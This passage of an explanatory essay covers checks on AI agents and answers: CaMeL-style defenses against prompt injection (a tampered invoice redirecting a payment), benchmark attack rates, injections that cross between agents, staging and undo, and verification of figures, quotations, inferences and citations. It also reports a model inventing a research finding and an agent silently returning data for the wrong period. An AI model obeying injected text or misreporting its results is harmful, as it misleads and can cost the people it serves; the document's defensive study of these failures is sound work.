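In Willison's original design, the invoice could still influence the values. If a thief has changed the account number, the second model will return the thief's number, and the correct plan will pay the thief. CaMeL therefore runs the plan in its own interpreter, which records the source of every value. When the first version of the plan reaches `pay`, the record shows that the account number came from the invoice, so the interpreter blocks the payment or prompts the owner to approve it. With the corrected version, the number comes from the address book and the payment goes through.

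Meijer's checker would have rejected the faulty plan before the agent opened the invoice. A rule applied at the moment of payment has a different advantage, because it can use the actual values. It could accept the number on the invoice if it matches Hillside's entry in the address book and alert the owner if it doesn't. The corrected plan ignores the number on the invoice, so the owner might never learn that someone had tampered with it or that Hillside had changed banks.

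Both methods rely on the address book. A plan could satisfy a carelessly written rule by copying the account number from the invoice into the address book and then paying that entry. The owner needs a second rule that only she can add or change payees.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. The system checks every route through a CaMeL plan in advance, sends the model an example of any violation so that the model can repair the plan, and leaves the remaining checks to CaMeL. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security rules for a standard set of tasks before running anything. Some of the others depended on facts such as who had access to a shared file when the plan ran. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the plan as a whole, such as requiring the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every security ticket it opens.

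### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

AgentDojo is a standard test of whether agents can do ordinary tasks without obeying hidden instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models, including more recent ones, in groups of agents that pass work to each other. On their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

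Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. If an invoice is marked "already paid", an ordinary agent can stop, but a CaMeL agent pays unless its plan provided for that case. Sometimes one agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby period instead, and the rest of the plan ran unchanged. Meijer had expected planning in code to make agents more reliable, though he noted that nobody had formally measured the effect.

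The strongest models gained little measured protection from CaMeL. Without it, the attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 but only 1.5 percent against Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. The case for using CaMeL with these models depends on attackers adapting their methods. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. Willison argues that stopping 99 percent of attacks is inadequate in security, because attackers will look for the other 1 percent. CaMeL's plan is fixed, so no wording on the invoice can add a step to it.

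All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. For example, a lead agent might include the invoice's text in a request to a payments agent, which then treats the whole message as its user's instructions, including anything the thief wrote. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. This reduced successful attacks to zero but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. Their version still has a weakness from the original interpreter, which can label a value as trusted even when untrusted data determined which value the plan used.

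These tests used CaMeL without any rules about data, so the lost tasks don't include legitimate actions that such rules would have blocked. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks with rules and without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17, including six of the 16 about banking. One of their example rules forbids taking the recipient or amount of a payment from an untrusted source. Under that rule, the agent couldn't pay Hillside's invoice unless the owner typed in the amount herself.

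Some tasks go uncompleted because of flaws in the benchmark. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that in an AgentDojo task that asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, the attack text replaced the payment details, so even an agent that ignored the attack could not finish. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) objects to counting only completed tasks, because systems that track data can also let an agent do more without human approval. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

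### Rules that someone has to write

Debenedetti and colleagues say that an important limitation of CaMeL is the work of writing and maintaining rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for setting permissions, and most shop owners would do no better. Models can draft rules, but Wang and colleagues cite a system whose model-written rules covered only 71 percent of those needed.

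Rules also go out of date. If Hillside changes banks, the owner has to update the address book before the agent can pay it, and a supplier she stopped using two years ago stays an approved payee until she removes it.

Even good rules allow wrong actions. The agent might pay Hillside's invoice twice, or pay for honey that never arrived. The rules would allow either one, because the money goes to an approved account and stays under the limit. The owner could add a rule against paying the same invoice twice, but she won't think of every possible mistake, so she also needs a way to reverse them.

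### Staging, snapshots and undo

*GoEX* argued in 2024 that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the command beforehand. It let an agent act, showed the user the result, and then let the user keep it (*commit*) or reverse it (*undo*).

GoEX had two ways to undo a change to a database. It could keep the change provisional until the user decided whether to keep it, which guarantees a clean reversal but can make other users wait. Or it could make the change at once and have the model write a reverse command, which GoEX tested on a small made-up database. Other users can then keep working, but the reverse command may be wrong.

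Suppose the shop has 12 jars of honey, the agent mistakenly adds 10 to the stock count, and customers then buy three. The count is now 19 but should be 9. A reverse command that subtracts 10 corrects it. A reverse command that sets the count back to 12 erases the three sales, although it would pass a test in which nobody bought anything between the mistake and the reversal.

For files, Patil and colleagues used Git, which programmers use to keep old copies of their code. Git covers only the folder it is set up in, but Zhong and colleagues found that 42 percent of the harm in their reports reached beyond the project's files. Among cases with a known outcome, 40 percent involved permanent loss and only 31 percent were easy to repair.

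Their file system, YoloFS, works at a lower level and covers changes made by any command. It holds changes back until the user accepts them (*staging*). It also takes *snapshots* after individual commands, so the agent can see what a command changed and go back to an earlier point. Users can add access rules while the agent works, so they don't have to write a complete set first.

### Actions that can't be undone

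An undo system can restore only what it controls. Suppose an agent installs a component that secretly changes a settings file and reads a password. Staging can discard the changed file, but if the component has already sent the password to someone, no file system can undo that.

| Action | Can the owner reverse it? | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the price list | Nothing to reverse | Limit which files the agent can read |
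| Editing a product description before publication | Yes | Staging, with review afterwards |
| Changing the stock count | Usually, if the reversal keeps later sales | Provisional changes or a tested reverse command |
| Sending an email | No, once the recipient has read it | Check the recipient and contents first |
| Paying a supplier | Only if the supplier or a bank cooperates | Check the payee and amount first |
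| Revealing a password | No, though she can change the password | Keep it out of the agent's reach |

Some tools come with descriptions that help with this sorting. Microsoft suggests always allowing tools that only read and have no contact with the outside world, and asking the user before destructive actions. A web search also only reads, but it sends the search terms outside the company, so it should run only if they contain nothing private.

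Messages and payments have to be checked before they are sent. Rules about recipients and amounts can handle most of these checks, so the owner has fewer approval prompts to answer. Patil and colleagues also suggest that online services offer a *dry run*, which shows what a request would do without carrying it out.

A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. The owner could have the agent schedule payments for the next morning and send her the list each evening. If she notices a second payment to Hillside on the list, she can cancel it herself before morning. By the next afternoon, she would have to ask Hillside to return the money.

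## Answers that carry their evidence

Many people who rely on a model never see a program, only a written answer to their question. Suppose the manager is thinking of moving his firm to a bigger warehouse, and asks a model whether sales have grown and whether the firm can leave its current lease. The model replies, "Sales rose 12% and the contract allows early exit." He can't run tests on this sentence, but the system can supply evidence for each part, and software can check some of that evidence before he reads the answer.

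The 12 percent is a figure from the sales records. The claim about early exit rests on a passage in the lease, which the system should quote, and on an inference from that passage to the firm's situation today. Suppose the passage is clause 14:

> After 24 months, the tenant may end this lease by giving 90 days' notice, provided that no rent is overdue.

### Figures that code fills in

A model can find the right record and still write the wrong number. To prevent this, the model can write a reference to the record and leave ordinary code to fill in the value. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, had early GPT models write summaries of basketball games this way. For the manager, the model would write something like

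`Sales rose {{ 100 * (q3_2026 / q3_2025 - 1) }}%`

If the records show sales of $2.00 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $2.24 million a year later, the code calculates 2.24/2.00 − 1 = 0.12 and prints "Sales rose 12%". The model can't misquote the amounts, because it never writes them. It can still use the wrong formula or the wrong field, such as orders received instead of sales.

In the basketball summaries, more than 99 percent of the references pointed to the right field. The researchers also tried having the model write plain text and then searching the table for matching numbers. This method found the right field only 35 to 46 percent of the time, as expected when the same number can appear in several fields. In a separate test, people who could see the field behind each number checked the text 20 percent faster on average.

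If no single field holds the answer, the model can write a read-only database query instead, though it may still use the wrong dates.

A model may also ignore the references and type a number itself. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, puts the check in the software that displays the answer. Each official figure is a record with an identifier, a date, a value and a unit. The model is supposed to attach an identifier to every number it writes. The software compares the number with the record and displays a "verified" mark if they match. A number without an identifier gets no mark. The model can't produce the mark itself, because the software ignores any ticks or the word "verified" in the model's text.

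Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, gives the example of the Philippine economy, which grew by 5.7 percent in 2024. Whether "6 percent" gets a mark depends on a rule that the data provider or the application chooses. A rule that requires an exact match rejects it, and one that allows rounding to whole numbers accepts it. These rules are small specifications and, like any specification, can be too weak. Solatorio's rounding rule rounds both numbers and compares the results, so it would also accept 6.4 percent. It would be safer to round only the official figure and require the model's number to equal the result.

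The mark also doesn't cover the words around the number, so "Sales fell 12%" would get the same mark as "Sales rose 12%". A figure for the wrong quarter would also get the mark if the model attached that quarter's identifier. The software can make these mistakes easier to notice by printing the record's label beside the number, for example "net sales, July–September 2026 against July–September 2025".

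### Quotations that software copies

The same method works for text. The model names a document and a passage, and software copies the passage from the stored file. Or the model writes out the quotation, and software searches the file for those exact words. Either way, an invented quotation never reaches the reader.

Without such a check, an invented finding is hard to notice. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a study. According to the summary, the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. Illingworth knew this was false only because he had written the study, which was about poetry workshops and did not cover memory. If Claude had been required to copy a passage containing the 27 percent figure, it would have found none.

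Even an exact quotation can mislead. If the model selects only "After 24 months, the tenant may end this lease by giving 90 days' notice", the quotation is accurate but omits the condition about overdue rent. Copying whole clauses reduces this risk. The manager should also be able to see which version of the lease the text came from, in case a later amendment replaced clause 14.

### Inferences that a solver checks

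With clause 14 in front of him, the manager still has to work out whether it applies to his firm. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service for such questions called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

1. A language model translates the written rules into logical formulas. People can then review, test and correct them.
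2. When an answer arrives, the service has models translate it three times into premises and a conclusion.
3. An SMT solver compares the three translations. If they don't agree, the service reports an ambiguity and gives no verdict.
4. If they agree, the solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises.

Leaving the notice period aside, clause 14 becomes "the firm may leave if and only if at least 24 months have passed and no rent is overdue". The verdict on "the firm may leave" then depends on the premises:

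| Premises | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 30 months have passed and no rent is overdue | Valid: the conclusion follows |
| 30 months have passed and some rent is overdue | Invalid: the opposite follows |
| 30 months have passed | Satisfiable: the conclusion may be true or false |

The model's answer doesn't mention rent, so the solver returns "satisfiable", with one example in which the firm may leave and one in which it may not. The model can use the examples to correct its answer to "the contract allows early exit if no rent is overdue".

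A model that reads rules as prose can get them wrong when several conditions interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park with a seasonal price, a discount for seniors, prepaid credits and a tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season. Without credits the ticket costs $35.75, so a chatbot says no, and two Claude models accepted that answer. A solver found that buying $15 worth of credits for $9 brings the total down to about $35.34, so $35.40 is enough.

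*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that checks confidentiality agreements against a company's negotiating policy. Models answer small factual questions about the agreement's text, and formal rules combine the answers into a verdict. If the verdict looks wrong, a lawyer can look through the answers for the mistake.

### What 99 percent accuracy means

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. The research paper gives the details. An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers to questions about written policies, three times each. These were its 1,689 decisions:

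| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

The paper reports a "soundness" of 99.4 percent because only 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. This is a rate, not soundness in the strict sense, and a service that approved nothing would score 100 percent.

Ten of the service's 179 approvals were wrong, or about one in 18, which is the more useful figure for a user who sees an approved answer. The service also failed to approve 85 percent of the valid answers. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42 percent. A single language model acting as judge approved more than twice as many valid answers, but about one in 12 of its approvals was wrong.

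An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that their clients are companies whose chatbots handle thousands of requests a day, and that a wrong promise to a customer does more harm than passing the question to an employee. That is reasonable, but the measure doesn't show how little the service approves.

The weak step is the translation into logic, which can go wrong in the same ways as any other formal specification. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, the 99 percent figure applies to "unambiguous translations". When the researchers used one translation instead of requiring three to agree, wrong approvals rose from 10 to 27.

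The policies in this test also had no human review. In a small separate study, people spent several hours correcting the formal version of Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and approvals of valid answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The reviewers had used some of the questions while making corrections, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. They also had to decide what the policy meant. For example, under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether that includes people who flew anyway.

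If the service doesn't approve an answer, the chatbot can revise it and try again. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent. As with tests, retrying gives wrong answers more chances to get through. The test included 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the source documents. After up to ten revisions, the service approved an answer to one of them. A single language model used as the judge approved answers to all 14.

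Even a correct "valid" verdict covers only what the formulas include. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service may approve this if the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine. The manager's premise that no rent is overdue also needs its own evidence, such as a figure from the payment records.

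### Dropping doubtful claims

Suppose the manager also asks for a short profile of a possible new landlord. The profile would draw on scattered sources, with no table to consult and no rules to reason from. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) offers a statistical guarantee for this kind of text. The method scores each claim, drops those below a threshold, and sets the threshold using past answers that people have checked.

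A model first splits the answer into separate claims. The researchers' most promising way to score them was to have the model answer the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers contain each claim. Suppose a past profile had these four:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The company owns 40 warehouses | 5 | yes |
| It began in 1987 | 4 | yes |
| It is listed on the stock exchange | 3 | no |
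| Its head office is in Leeds | 1 | yes |

This profile needs a threshold of 4, because a threshold of 3 would let in the false claim. A threshold of 4 keeps two claims, both correct, but it also removes the correct claim about Leeds.

The method works out the threshold that each past answer needs and sorts these thresholds from smallest to largest. If there are *n* past answers and the user will tolerate an error rate of *α*, it chooses the one in position

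*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 labelled answers and an allowance of 10 percent, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the method takes the 90th smallest threshold.

A new answer also needs a certain threshold to remove all its false claims, but nobody knows what it is. If the new question is drawn in the same way as the 99 old ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 cases out of 100 it is no higher than the chosen threshold, so every claim that remains is correct. At least 90 percent of filtered answers will therefore contain no false claim. This guarantee holds even with bad scores, but the threshold then has to be so high that little text survives.

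Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. For short biographies, filtering out roughly half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 30 to 80 percent. One answer listed four people called John Estes, and the filtered version kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, with his profession and dates.

### An average guarantee

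The 90 percent is an average over all questions, and accuracy can be much lower for some kinds of question. Suppose 80 percent of the manager's questions are about companies, and the filtered answers to these are always right. The other 20 percent are about leases, and half of the filtered answers to these contain a false claim. The overall rate is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 percent, as promised, but he would be wrong to be 90 percent confident in an answer about a lease.

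The guarantee also holds only on average over the choice of labelled answers. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of correct answers typically varied by about nine percentage points across splits. They expect this variation to shrink with more labelled answers.

The guarantee fails if the new answers differ from the old ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set thresholds using answers from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from other models. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar falsehoods to the labelled answers restored the target rate, but filtering then left many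 more answers empty.

An empty answer counts as correct under this guarantee because it contains no false claim. A user who asks for 99 percent instead of 90 may get empty answers more often. Chen and colleagues therefore propose also measuring whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question.

The guarantee can fail even when the model stays the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models, varying only the precision of their stored numbers and the randomness in their choice of words. When thresholds set under one configuration were used under another, the answers looked much more reliable than they were. A company that moves to a cheaper configuration should therefore have people label a new set of answers.

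Dropping claims can also change the meaning of the rest. If a filter removes the low-scoring clause "provided that no rent is overdue", the remaining sentence overstates what the lease guarantees. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to chains of reasoning, where a step may make sense only with earlier ones.

### Whether citations support the claims

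Most AI products offer none of these checks and only attach links to web pages. A linked page may not exist, may be about something else, or may be on the right subject but not support the claim. The last failure is the most common. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write long reports. With the strongest models, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to relevant pages, but only 39 to 77 percent of the citations were factually accurate. Accuracy fell as the agents searched more.

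Other tests give better figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim for 78 percent of citations from OpenAI's research agent and 94 percent of those from Claude with web search. In another benchmark it cites, the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality. The tests differ in their questions and in how strictly they define support, so none of these numbers is a general error rate.

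The most widely used citations are probably those in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many Google results. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources. According to The Decoder, an analysis by the startup Oumi found that about nine in ten summaries were correct, but the links didn't fully support 56 percent of the correct ones, up from 37 percent with an older Google model. On those numbers, only about 40 percent of the summaries were both correct and fully supported.

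The two results can both be right, because one counts claims and the other counts whole answers. If one claim in nine lacks support and the unsupported claims are scattered at random, an answer with seven claims has a 1 − (8/9)⁷ = 56 percent chance of containing at least one. Oumi also used language models to judge correctness and support, and had to adjust for those models' errors.

Most of the summaries were correct, so a poorly supported claim may still be true. But a reader who opens the link can't tell whether it is.

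### Whether readers open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to those pages and in 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

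These data can't show that the summaries caused the drop in clicks, as *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) acknowledges. Summaries appear more often for questions and long searches, which may lead to fewer clicks even without a summary. The 1 percent also doesn't mean that people would check so rarely before an expensive decision, since many searches are for things that hardly matter.

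People check references more often in chatbots, but it's still unusual. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), they did so most with ChatGPT, moving the pointer over about 22 percent of references and clicking on about 12 percent. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. Experts may not do much better. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers of scientific papers said they don't check references thoroughly.

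Links that readers don't open can do harm, because they make an answer look more reliable. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links increased people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. But in an experiment described in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, although some still relied on it too much.

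The form of the evidence also affects whether people notice errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people used the full source, a retrieved passage or a model's explanation to check facts that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Those given explanations checked quickly but were less likely to notice errors. The manager's system should therefore print clause 14 directly below the answer, where he can read it without clicking, and leave out any explanation of why the clause applies.

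### What these checks leave out

An answer can mislead by leaving something out, even if every figure, quotation and inference in it is right. Sales may have risen 12 percent because of one large order that won't come again. Clause 14 may allow early exit while clause 22 charges six months' rent for it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measured this problem separately from whether citations support their claims. Its research agent cited only about 40 percent of the evidence it should have used, because its search missed the rest. The manager can reduce the risk by deciding in advance what every answer must include, such as sales for the last eight quarters and every clause that mentions ending the lease. Ordinary code can collect these without relying on the model to select them.

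The sources may also be false. If someone entered an order twice, the query will count it twice and the figure will still get its mark. A digital signature can show who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but the issuer may have been wrong or dishonest. On the open web, false claims are easy to find and cite. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked several chatbots about fake images and false stories that were circulating online. The chatbots repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its corrections.

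No source can confirm a forecast in time for the decisions that depend on it. If the model writes "Sales will rise another 12% next year", a manager may have to decide whether to sign for a bigger warehouse a year before he knows if the forecast was right. The system can still show him the past figures and the method behind the forecast, and compare the model's earlier forecasts with what happened.

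Whether he should sign is a judgement that depends on how much risk the firm can bear and what else it could do with the money. He may not have told the model either of these. A system can check the facts behind a recommendation, but two managers with the same verified facts could reasonably decide differently.
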